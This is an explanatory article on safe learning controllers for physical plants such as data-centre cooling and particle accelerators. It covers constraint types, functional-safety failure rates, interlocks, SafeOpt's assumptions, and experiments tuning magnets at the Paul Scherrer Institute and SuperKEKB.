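# Learning Controllers for Physical Infrastructure under Hard Safety Limits

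## Hard limits and the risk of learning by trial

Automatic controllers run most large physical infrastructure, from the chillers that cool a data centre to the compressors on a gas pipeline. Engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. A conventional controller follows rules that people wrote and tuned in advance. A learning controller adjusts its own rules based on measured results, to try to do the same work with less energy or wear. To learn, it has to try settings whose effects are uncertain, which researchers call exploration, and a wrong guess can overheat a server or overload a cable. Temperatures, pressures and line currents have hard limits, which must hold at every moment, so staying well below a temperature limit at night does not make up for exceeding it in the afternoon.

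Research on how to learn without breaking such limits is called safe reinforcement learning or safe exploration, and it draws as much on robotics and control theory as on machine learning. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, put the literature at over a thousand publications, up from tens a few years before. Those publications use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength.

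### A cooling plant as a control problem

In a data hall, for example, chilled water cools the air, fans push the air past the servers, and the operators may require that air entering the servers never exceed 27 °C. A sensor measures the air temperature. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the value it should hold, say 24 °C, and moves an actuator, here the valve that admits chilled water, to close the gap. This loop then repeats. A disturbance is anything outside the controller's control that changes the temperature, such as a new batch of computing jobs or a hot afternoon. A learned controller can choose the loop's setpoints, or replace the loop and move the valve itself.

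The simplest model of learning here is the bandit problem. Suppose the controller chooses a chilled-water temperature aₜ on the morning of day t and observes the day's energy saving that night as f(aₜ) plus noise, where f is unknown. Earlier choices have no effect on today's result, and the controller learns nothing directly about the settings it didn't choose. The usual measure of performance is regret, the sum over all days of f(b) − f(aₜ), where b is the best setting. To keep regret low, the controller has to explore enough to find b and then mostly stop exploring. A safe bandit problem adds another unknown function g(a), here the day's highest inlet temperature, and requires g(aₜ) ≤ 27 °C every day, including the days spent learning.

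At five-minute steps the bandit model no longer fits, because water and walls store heat and each action changes the conditions for the next. The standard model is then a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines it with a set of states s (temperatures, server load, weather), a set of actions a (valve positions, fan speeds), a reward r(s, a), and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. An episode is a run of fixed length, such as a day. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected total reward when P is unknown except through experience.

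Stored heat also changes which actions are safe. If the inlet air is at 26.5 °C and rising by 0.2 °C a minute, and colder water takes five minutes to arrive, the air will reach 27.5 °C whatever the controller does now. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) makes the general point that a learner cannot stay within a limit by stopping just short of an unsafe state, because every policy it tries must be able to stay safe indefinitely.

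### Three strengths of constraint

Let N be the number of five-minute steps in a day at which the inlet air exceeds 27 °C. A designer can ask for any of the following:

- a budget on expected cost: E[N] ≤ d
- a bound on the probability of any violation: P(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ
- no violation at all: N = 0 on every day that can occur

A Markov decision process with this kind of budget is called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi and colleagues explain that budgets are popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same methods handle both. Budgets are also the weakest of the three constraints. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) observe in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a budget allows violations in every run as long as their amount stays below the threshold. With d = 1, a policy that overheats the servers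 for five minutes each afternoon meets the budget, even though its daily violation probability is 1. A policy that stays within the limit for 99 days and spends 100 steps, more than eight hours, above it on the hundredth also meets the budget. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) argues for constraining the probability itself partly because a policy with a small average cost can still have a real chance of an unsafe run.

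A tight enough budget does control the probability. N is at least 1 whenever any violation occurs and at least 0 otherwise, so taking averages gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ d,

which is a case of Markov's inequality. A budget of 0.01 expected violations a day keeps the chance of any violation that day to 1% or less. A budget of 1 or more implies nothing. Chen and colleagues put the same result in terms of the share of steps that are safe: for an episode of T + 1 steps, an expected safe share of at least 1 − δ/(T + 1) makes the whole episode safe with probability at least 1 − δ. For a day of 288 steps and δ = 0.01, that share is 99.9965%.

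The inequality depends on how the designer counts violations. If a tenth of a degree over the limit is assigned a cost of only 0.1, an expected cost of 0.01 still permits such a violation on one day in ten. Discounting causes a similar problem. Many algorithms multiply costs by a factor γ for each step into the future, and at γ = 0.99 a violation on the last step of the day counts for about 0.056. Wachi and colleagues therefore set γ = 1 in their version of the theorem.

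A low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of violations. Suppose a pump fault on one day in 1,000 puts the system over the limit for 100 steps. The daily violation probability is 0.001, but the expected count is 0.1. A designer who wants δ = 0.01 and enforces it through a budget of 0.01 expected violations would therefore reject this policy, even though its violation probability is a tenth of what δ allows. Chen and colleagues show that the reward lost in this way is at most λδT/(T + 1), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which reward rises as the constraint is loosened. Where the limit is easy to keep, λ is small and using a budget loses little reward.

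Ruling out violations altogether takes much more knowledge of the plant. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, but notes that they require accurate models and reduce performance somewhat. In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) prove a guarantee of no violations for a learned policy and test their method on a simulated robot arm. The proof covers deterministic systems, and the guarantee applies only after training.

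A controller that learns on the plant itself needs a safety guarantee that holds during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms for online learning under a budget that must hold in expectation, and only one has a safety guarantee that covers training. They list eight for a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability 1, and seven of those have such a guarantee. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, warn that the common budget methods typically satisfy their constraint only in the long run and may violate it an unbounded number of times before then.

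When a safety guarantee holds "with high probability", that probability may not be the chance of avoiding a violation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy tried stays within an expected-cost budget. This is different from a 1 − 2δ chance of a day without overheating. The confidence can also fall as learning continues. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) let the designer constrain the probability of any violation in an episode. They prove that the policy stays close to that constraint over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability allowed for each update. At δ = 0.0001, the lower bound falls to 90% after a thousand updates.

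### What a small probability comes to in a year

The probability in Brunke and colleagues' definition applies to each time step, whereas the one in Chen and colleagues' definition applies to a whole episode. The difference is very large for a plant that runs all year.

A controller that acts every five minutes takes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 steps a year. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating a limit, the controller will average about 10.5 violations a year. If the steps are also independent, the chance of a year without a violation is about 1 in 37,000. To keep the yearly probability of any violation to 1% or less, the per-step probability p must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^105,120 ≤ 0.01, so p can be at most about 9.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 10 million.

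A violation probability of 1 in 10.5 million per step is enough to meet the yearly target whether or not the steps are independent, because the chance of at least one violation never exceeds the sum of the per-step chances. So strict a figure may not be necessary, though, if violations are dependent. Real violations come in runs, since air that is too hot at noon is probably still too hot at 12:05. If each run lasts 20 steps, a per-step rate about 20 times higher gives the same yearly probability of at least one violation.

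IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, already provides a scale for such numbers. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The standard grades safety functions, such as "close this valve when the pressure reaches the limit", into four safety integrity levels (SIL). Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces the failure rates permitted at each level. Functions that act at most once a year count as low demand and have a failure limit per demand; the rest have a limit per hour. The last column below converts the hourly rate to five-minute steps.

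| SIL | Low demand: failures per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour | Same rate per 5-minute step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹¹ to 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

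A yearly violation probability of 1% falls near the strict end of SIL 1, the least demanding level. A violation rate of 1 in 10,000 per step is 120 times the maximum for SIL 1.

The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because crossing 27 °C is not necessarily a dangerous failure and a learned controller fails differently from a worn valve. In its overview of the standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) separates random hardware failures from systematic ones, which have causes such as faulty specifications and software errors. A failure caused by a learned controller's wrong estimate of the plant is systematic, since the controller will make the same mistake whenever the same conditions return. The overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents, which found that faulty specification was the most common primary cause, at 44%.

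### Interlocks and operators' limits

Most plants back up the controller with an interlock, a separate protection system that shuts equipment down when a measurement reaches a limit. (Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, calls this function a trip and reserves "interlock" for a device that blocks a hazardous command, but the word is often used for both.) In the data hall, an interlock might cut power to the servers at 35 °C. The operators chose the 27 °C limit themselves, perhaps to satisfy a service contract, and left room above it. HSE distinguishes normal operating limits, which the process controller maintains, from safe operating limits, which the protection system enforces, and asks for an adequate margin between them. The operators may owe a penalty payment if the temperature passes 27 °C, but passing 35 °C stops the service and can destroy the equipment if the interlock fails.

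Letting a learning controller explore freely is risky even in a plant with an interlock, because the interlock can fail each time it is needed. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives a worked example of a pressure-protection system with three transmitters, of which two must agree, and two shut-off valves, of which one is enough. The system fails about 1.3 times per 1,000 demands, or 3.4 times after allowing for tests that miss some faults and for more faults that affect several components at once. At the higher figure, if the plant needs the system once in ten years, protection fails about once in 2,950 years. If a learning controller triggers it 10.5 times a year, protection fails roughly once in 28 years. That demand rate also puts the system outside the low-demand category for which its designers did the calculation.

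HSE wants designers to account for the failure rate of an ordinary control system where its failures place more demands on the protection system, and to keep the two systems independent. A learned controller and an interlock that share one temperature sensor are not independent, because if the sensor drifts low, both receive false readings. HSE will not accept a claimed failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system that does not count as safety-related. A human operator on standby adds only limited protection. HSE's typical figure for operators failing to take the correct action is one demand in ten, or one in a hundred with exceptional care in the design.

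### Why some knowledge must come first

Running a learned controller and counting its violations would take too long to show that it respects a hard limit. An owner would need about 300 years of operation without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the yearly violation probability is below 1%. Brunke and colleagues state that guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure that the designer puts into the problem.

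A learner with no assumptions cannot guarantee that even its first action is safe. Suppose it may choose among 20 chilled-water settings with no information about them. However it chooses, even at random, at least one setting has a 5% or lower chance of being picked. If that setting is the only safe one, which the learner cannot rule out, its first action breaks the limit with probability at least 95%. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states the same impossibility and makes the usual assumption to avoid it, that the learner starts with a baseline policy that satisfies the constraint with a known margin.

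Knowing one safe setting is not enough for a controller to try others safely. It also needs an assumption that links settings it has tried to settings it has not, and the mildest is smoothness. For example, the controller might assume that raising the chilled-water temperature by 1 °C never raises the inlet air temperature by more than 1.5 °C. If water at 8 °C gives inlet air at 22 °C, which is 5 °C below the limit, then every water temperature up to 11.3 °C must be safe. If the controller then tries 11 °C and measures inlet air at 24 °C, it can extend the safe range to 13 °C. The settings that pass this test form the safe set, which the controller enlarges by exploring only inside it. Noisy measurements require a statistical version of the test, and many methods use a Gaussian process, a model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each untried setting. If the true slope is 3 rather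 than 1.5 somewhere, perhaps because a valve is already fully open, the guarantee no longer holds, and the data may not reveal this in advance.

A model of the plant lets a controller take larger steps. In robust model-predictive control, which Brunke and colleagues describe, the controller uses the model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and plans again. It plans within limits that are tighter than the real ones by enough to cover the model's largest possible error, which the designer must know in advance.

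The remaining common assumption is that there is a fallback controller, a conventional controller that people trust to be safe. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) describes how this works in real critical systems. When the plant nears its limits, a supervisory mechanism halts the learner, and a safe heuristic runs the plant until it is well away from them again. The handover has to come early enough to allow for stored heat, so someone must know how fast the plant can recover.

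Some theory instead uses the fallback to keep the average violation within a budget. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) finds that papers which assume a safe fallback action generally also assume that the violation at any step is bounded and that the baseline has a known amount of slack. Together, these assumptions let the learner explore aggressively with some known probability. Suppose the budget is an average violation of 0.05 per step, the baseline averages 0.03, and the violation at any step is at most 1. The learner can then take any actions on 2% of steps and still average at most 0.0494. This meets the budget, but the air may exceed the limit on every one of those steps, so the proof doesn't help an owner with a hard limit.

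### Stationarity and simulators

All of these arguments depend on stationarity, the assumption that demand and the plant's behaviour follow the same statistical pattern over time. (A "stationary policy" is something else, a policy whose action depends only on the current state.) The assumption is easy to miss in the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), because P has no time index. A safe set measured in January, with cold air outside and half the servers idle, can include settings that overheat the hall in July. Dirt that slowly insulates the heat exchangers has the same effect even if the weather stays the same. Including outdoor temperature and server load in the state helps, because the plant's response to a given temperature and load changes less over time than the temperature and load themselves. But the first heatwave is then in a region of the state space with no data, where the learner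 must again rely on smoothness or a fallback.

A simulator, a program that computes how the plant would respond to an action, lets a policy make its early mistakes, such as overheating a hall, without damaging the real plant. How well the policy then transfers to the plant depends on the simulator's accuracy near the limit, where small errors have large effects. Suppose a simulator predicts a daily peak temperature that averages 26 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and a normal distribution. The chance of exceeding 27 °C is about 1 in 2,300 a day. If the simulator reads 0.2 °C low, the true chance is about 1 in 260. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* identifies this sensitivity as a reason why probability constraints are harder than budgets, since a slight model error moves probability across the threshold and changes which policies qualify.

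Simulator training can work well in practice. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further learning, though they acknowledge that their implementation did not meet all the assumptions of their theorems. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* recommends soft penalties during training and a hard filter on every action once the policy runs on the real system. Such a filter needs its own model, and many plants lack one that is both accurate and fast enough to consult before each action.

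## Tuning a proton accelerator without tripping it

Simulators of particle accelerators are usually too inaccurate for tuning, so operators try settings on the real machine. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, automated this work at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) delivers a 1.3-megawatt beam, which researchers use to make muons and neutrons. Some protons stray from the beam and can damage the surrounding equipment or make it radioactive. Monitors measure these losses, and an interlock stops the beam if a signal reaches its limit. Restarting after such a trip takes time. Operators keep the losses down by adjusting the currents in quadrupole magnets, which shape the beam.

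Once the beam has settled, its losses depend on the present currents and hardly on earlier ones, so this is a safe bandit problem. The goal is to minimise a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals while keeping each of 224 signals below its own limit. These 224 signals come mostly from loss monitors and from current and temperature sensors. Bayesian optimisation suits this problem because each trial is slow. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses the model to choose the next trial. The safe version allows only trials that the model predicts, at a stated confidence, will keep every signal within its limit.

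### The SafeOpt algorithm

Most safe Bayesian optimisation builds on SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested the algorithm on film ratings and on records of spinal stimulation in injured rats. The original version tries to maximise a single unknown function f while never choosing a setting where f is below a threshold h.

SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, which treats the values of f at any group of settings as jointly normal. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at two settings, and with the usual kernels this is high for neighbours and falls towards zero with distance. After readings y at settings x₁ to xₜ, the prediction m and variance s² at an untried setting x are

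m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x),

where K holds the kernel values between pairs of tried settings, k(x) holds those between x and each tried setting, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The confidence bounds are l(x) = m(x) − √β s(x) and u(x) = m(x) + √β s(x). They are narrow near settings that the algorithm has tried and wide elsewhere, and β sets how cautious they are.

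Each round has five steps:

1. Recompute the bounds with the latest reading, keeping the old bound wherever it is tighter.
2. Add to the safe set every setting x′ for which some safe x has l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. Here d is distance and L is the steepest slope that f can have.
3. Find the expanders, the safe settings where a good enough result would add something new to the safe set. These satisfy u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ still outside it.
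4. Find the possible optima, the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
5. Try whichever expander or possible optimum has the widest bounds.

The expanders matter because reaching a better setting may require testing poor ones first. Sui and colleagues also ran a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because it never tested poor settings at the edge of the safe set.

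### What the guarantee requires

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried is safe and the algorithm eventually recommends a setting within ε of the best one it can safely reach. The violation probability δ covers the whole learning run, however long it lasts. The result needs all of the following:

- The algorithm starts with at least one setting, and every starting setting is safe.
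- The set of possible settings is finite.
- f depends only on the current setting, and so does not change with time.
- The slope of f never exceeds L, which the designer knows.
- The measurement noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and never exceeds a known size.
- f belongs to the family of functions that the kernel generates, and its squared norm in that family is at most a known number B.
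- The width of the bounds follows βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ log³(t/δ), where γₜ is the most information that t readings can give about f.

The norm is defined on the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions built by adding up weighted copies of the kernel centred at different settings. For a sum f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is ΣΣ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). The norm is large if f takes large values or changes quickly compared with the kernel.

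The formula for β is extremely conservative. With B = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, it puts the bounds 171 standard deviations from the prediction at the first reading, while published implementations use two to four.

Even when everything in the list holds, SafeOpt can miss the best safe setting. It explores outward from its starting point, so it never finds a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) cross such gaps in *GoSafe* by monitoring the system during each trial and switching to a backup policy if it nears a limit. They demonstrated the method on a pendulum. It works only where the backup policy has time to act before the system crosses the limit.

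### One magnet and one reading

Kirschner and colleagues rescale each of the 224 signals as g = (signal − limit)/limit, so −1 means no signal and 0 means the signal is at its limit. They also rescale each magnet's 4-ampere allowed range to run from 0 to 1. They count a setting as safe if the upper confidence bound on every signal is below that signal's limit. They use only the Gaussian process bounds and not the slope L, an option Sui and colleagues also describe.

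Suppose there is only one magnet and one signal, and a noise-free reading gives g = −0.8, which is 20% of the limit. Kirschner and colleagues use the Matérn-5/2 kernel, which depends only on the distance r between two settings:

k(r) = (1 + √5r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5r/ℓ).

The lengthscale ℓ, set to 0.2, determines how quickly the correlation fades. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Far from the reading, an upper bound two standard deviations above the mean is therefore +2, which is three times the limit, so the algorithm treats untried settings as unsafe until it has evidence that they are safe.

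At distance r from the reading, the prediction is −0.8k(r) and the standard deviation is √(1 − k(r)²). With bounds of two standard deviations, a setting is safe if

−0.8k(r) + 2√(1 − k(r)²) ≤ 0,

which requires k(r) ≥ 0.928. For ℓ = 0.2 this holds up to r = 0.061. The algorithm may move the magnet by 0.24 amperes in either direction, take another reading and extend the safe set from there.

The kernel depends only on r/ℓ, so raising the lengthscale from 0.2 to 0.5 widens the safe set by a factor of 2.5, to 0.153 on either side. The single reading doesn't show which lengthscale is right. At the edge of the wider set, the chance that the signal is over its limit is 2.3% under the model with ℓ = 0.5, but 24% if the correct lengthscale is 0.2. In that case the learner would run about ten times the risk it calculated, and a trip could be the first sign of the mistake.

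Kirschner and colleagues illustrate the same mistake on a made-up function, where a lengthscale that is too long leads to an unsafe trial. They set the lengthscale partly by having an operator look at a plot of the predicted safe set and shorten the lengthscale if the set looks too large.

### Line search, step limit and margin

Searching the whole safe set for the best next trial takes a lot of computation with 16 magnets, so Kirschner and colleagues split the search into two easier ones. The algorithm first tries settings close to the current best one, two for each magnet, and picks the most promising. It then tries ten settings along the line through the old best setting and the new one. A full cycle with 16 magnets takes 42 trials. A simpler variant skips the first search and adjusts one magnet at a time.

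Both variants can work under a step limit, which keeps each trial on the line within 0.1 of the current best setting, a tenth of a magnet's range. The feedback loops that stabilise the beam may fail to follow an abrupt change, and larger steps take longer to settle. At HIPA, a variant without the step limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish. The step limit also gives some protection against a wrong lengthscale. In the example above, a learner that wrongly assumes ℓ = 0.5 would stop at a distance of 0.1, where the chance of breaking the safety limit is 12% instead of 24%.

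The third precaution is a 10% margin, so a setting counts as safe only if the upper bound is at most −0.1. The margin is needed because the Gaussian process predicts the average reading at a setting, and a single noisy reading can trip the machine even when the average is within the limit.

In their experiments, Kirschner and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the bounds one standard deviation wide. The table shows how these choices affect the example. The last column gives the probability under the model that the average signal exceeds its limit at the edge of the safe set.

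| Lengthscale | Bounds (standard deviations) | Margin | Safe distance | In amperes | Chance of exceeding the limit at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | none | 0.061 | 0.24 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | none | 0.153 | 0.61 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 10% | 0.053 | 0.21 | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 1 | none | 0.116 | 0.46 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 10% | 0.100 | 0.40 | 12% |

The margin helps more as readings accumulate and the standard deviation shrinks. At a standard deviation of 0.05, a setting at the edge has a predicted signal of −0.15, three standard deviations below the limit, so the chance that the signal exceeds the limit falls to 0.13%.

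These percentages are for one signal in one trial. If every signal were at the edge at once, keeping the chance of exceeding any of 224 limits below 1% in a trial could require bounds of about 3.9 standard deviations. Most signals are far from their limits at any time, so the real risk is much smaller than in that case. Still, one standard deviation is a practical choice that no theorem justifies.

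### The tests on HIPA and SwissFEL

To protect the machine, the first tests used a beam of 100 microamperes, about a twentieth of the production current. Kirschner and colleagues detuned five magnets and let each algorithm try to reduce the resulting losses. For comparison, they ran two common methods that do not account for limits. Nelder-Mead keeps a small group of trial settings and repeatedly replaces the worst one. CMA-ES draws its trials from a normal distribution, which it shifts towards the better results.

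Nelder-Mead tripped the machine at step 12. Kirschner and colleagues' Bayesian method tripped it at step 19 when they ran it without constraints. This second result is more useful for comparison with the safe variants, because the constrained and unconstrained versions of the method differ mainly in whether they model the limits. CMA-ES exceeded a limit at step 12 without causing a trip, which was possible because the researchers used a signal's warning level as its limit wherever it had one. The safe variants caused no trips. They reduced the losses about as far as CMA-ES did, and the step-limited line search did so fastest.

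The second test used 16 magnets at full production current, about 1,930 microamperes. The magnets started at their normal settings, which were already close to the best, so there was less to gain. CMA-ES tripped the machine, and its run ended after 50 steps. The safe variant that adjusts one magnet at a time tripped it after 110 steps. The step-limited line search completed two runs without a trip.

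Kirschner and colleagues attribute the safe variant's failure to an earlier software configuration. It had no safety margin and merged the 224 limits into one function, defined as the largest of the rescaled signals at each setting. They suggest that either noise pushed a signal over a limit it was already very close to, or the merged function was not smooth enough for the model.

An example shows how merging could do this. Suppose one signal stays at −0.3 while another rises steadily as the magnet moves, from −0.9 to −0.6, −0.3 and then 0. Separate models for each signal would record the second one's rise from the start. A learner that receives only the larger value gets −0.3 three times in a row, then 0, which is the limit.

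The step-limited line search used the same configuration at full current, so its two clean runs were due partly to luck or partly to its choice of directions. They are also weak evidence, because a method that trips the machine in three runs out of four would still have two clean runs in a row about 6% of the time. The low-current test used the improved configuration, with a margin and separate limits, but the signals in that test were further from their limits.

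The institute's X-ray laser, SwissFEL, provided a third test. The algorithms adjusted target positions for the beam to maximise the energy of the light pulses. The paper gives 10 adjustable parameters in its text but 24 in the figure caption. CMA-ES and the safe variants with and without a step limit all reached similar pulse energies, but without the limit the energy often dropped sharply during tuning, which would disturb anyone using the light. Kirschner and colleagues saw no losses in this experiment, so it provides little evidence about safety.

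### A norm that operators cannot check

To get SafeOpt's full guarantee, an owner would need to know the norm of each constraint function. In the simplest version of the result, given in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), bounds of B standard deviations are certain to hold if readings have no noise and the norm is at most B. The two-standard-deviation bounds in the magnet example would therefore be certain to hold if the norm of the signal's function were at most 2.

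It is hard to bound the norm from operating experience. A function that climbs from −0.8 to 0 over a distance of 0.061 has a norm of at least 2.15 if the kernel's lengthscale is 0.2, and at least 5.1 if it is 0.5. An operator may well know how sharply a loss signal responds to a magnet, but only at a few settings, and the norm depends on the whole function and on the kernel.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, centre their criticism on this. They review the known mathematical characterisations of the norm and find none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some of the formulas give numbers from samples of a function, but these are generally lower bounds, which are no use for safety. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem either, because it restricts exploration. With a bound of 10 in the noise-free magnet example,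 the safe set reaches only 0.012, or 0.05 amperes, and in a noisy problem the algorithm may be unable to explore at all.

Fiedler and colleagues also measured what happens when the bounds are wrong. They generated a random function of norm 10 and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times. When they set the bounds at two standard deviations, a common shortcut, 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. When they used a proven formula with δ set to 0.01 and the true norm, no run was unsafe. With the norm misstated as 2.5, the same formula gave 1,338 unsafe runs, where a valid guarantee would allow about 100. The function was artificial, and designers of a real system would probably choose a kernel more carefully, but the experiment shows that a proof offers little protection if one of its inputs is guessed.

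*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently be shown to be safe in practice while they depend on a bound on the norm. The criticism changes little for HIPA, because Kirschner and colleagues never relied on the theorem's β, and they warn that no method can guarantee safety on a machine that behaves in ways the algorithm does not account for. The criticism matters much more to an owner who buys a controller because its documentation cites SafeOpt's theorem.

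Fiedler and colleagues' main remedy, LoSBO, judges safety with the smoothness rule from the chilled-water example instead of the Gaussian process. It first adds the largest possible noise to the last reading. If the noise never exceeds 0.05 and the slope never exceeds 10, the magnet can move (0.8 − 0.05)/10 = 0.075, or 0.3 amperes, from the setting that gave the reading of −0.8. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try, but a bad model now affects only performance.

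If the two bounds are right, LoSBO's guarantee is absolute, with no δ. The slope bound is still an assumption, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that nobody can safely estimate it by experiment beforehand, because the experiments would themselves have to be safe. Its advantage is that someone who has run the machine for years can judge whether it is plausible. A slope of 10, for example, means that one ampere changes the signal by at most 2.5 times its limit. There is no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting, although it did well in Fiedler and colleagues' simulations.

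Other researchers estimate the norm from data, so the designer no longer has to supply it. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the run, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. PACSBO still assumes that the true function belongs to the kernel's family. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* drops the norm bound and instead limits the rate of violations to a chosen level, which cannot be zero. That suits a plant where an occasional violation does little harm, but at HIPA a rate of 2% could mean a trip every 50 trials.

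### What safety costs in the linear case

Safety also slows learning, and theorists can quantify the slowdown when the functions are linear. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a learner that chooses a vector of settings x and incurs an average loss of θᵀx, where θ is unknown. Every choice must satisfy θᵀMx ≤ c, where the matrix M and the number c are known. The learner observes only a noisy value of the loss, not the constrained quantity.

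Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, begins with random choices from a small region that is safe for every θ the designer considers possible. These trials narrow the range of possible values of θ. The algorithm then considers only choices that are safe for all the remaining values, and takes the one that would perform best if the most favourable of those values were true.

An ordinary linear bandit algorithm has regret that grows roughly as √T over T rounds. A safe one can do worse because the best setting may lie outside its current safe set. Amani and colleagues call the extra loss the "regret of safety". This loss depends on the safety gap, the distance between the constrained quantity and its limit at the best safe setting. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, a first phase of limited length brings the best setting into the safe set, and regret returns to roughly √T. Halving the gap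 makes that phase about four times as long. If the gap is zero or unknown, their bound grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, T^(2/3) is 100 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 32 for √T, and 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000.

A gap of zero is likely to be common in infrastructure, since the cheapest way to cool a server hall is often to let it run up to its temperature limit. Amani and colleagues left open whether the slower rate could be avoided, and later work suggests that it can. In *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019) choose settings by sampling a plausible θ at random. Their regret grows at the same √T rate, up to logarithms, as that of the same method without safety constraints. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) describes a modified algorithm with regret of order √T log T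 in Amani and colleagues' setting.

Staying within a safety limit still slows learning, by an amount that depends on where the learner starts. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) proves that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)², where r₀ is the reward of the known safe action, c₀ is its cost and τ is the limit on cost. With r₀ = 0.5, this comes to 50 if the safe action's cost is 0.1 below the limit, and 5,000 if it is 0.01 below. A learner that starts close to a limit can take only tiny steps, whose effects are hard to distinguish from noise. The accelerator's response is not linear, but the same problem would arise at full beam current, where the signals start nearer their limits.

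### Newer work on accelerators

Two recent projects restrict how far and how fast the settings move, without modelling the loss limits. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (Kato and Mitsuka, 2025) describes a tool that tuned the injection of particles into the storage rings of SuperKEKB, an electron–positron collider in Japan, during normal physics runs. Each search of 40 trials stayed inside a small region that experienced operators had judged safe, and the next search could centre on the best setting found. Between trials, the software adjusted the magnets in small increments.

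They used the tool on 12 measurement days in late 2024, adjusting only three parameters, and it never caused a beam abort. (Even if the chance of an abort were 20% a day, 12 days would pass without one about 7% of the time.) On six of the days, injection efficiency rose by more than normal fluctuation could explain. On one of those, it went from 54.5% to 68.4%, which allowed the collider to run at a record beam current. The method's safety also depends on a smoothness assumption, that losses do not jump within a small enough region, but operators had tested this one over years of running the machine.

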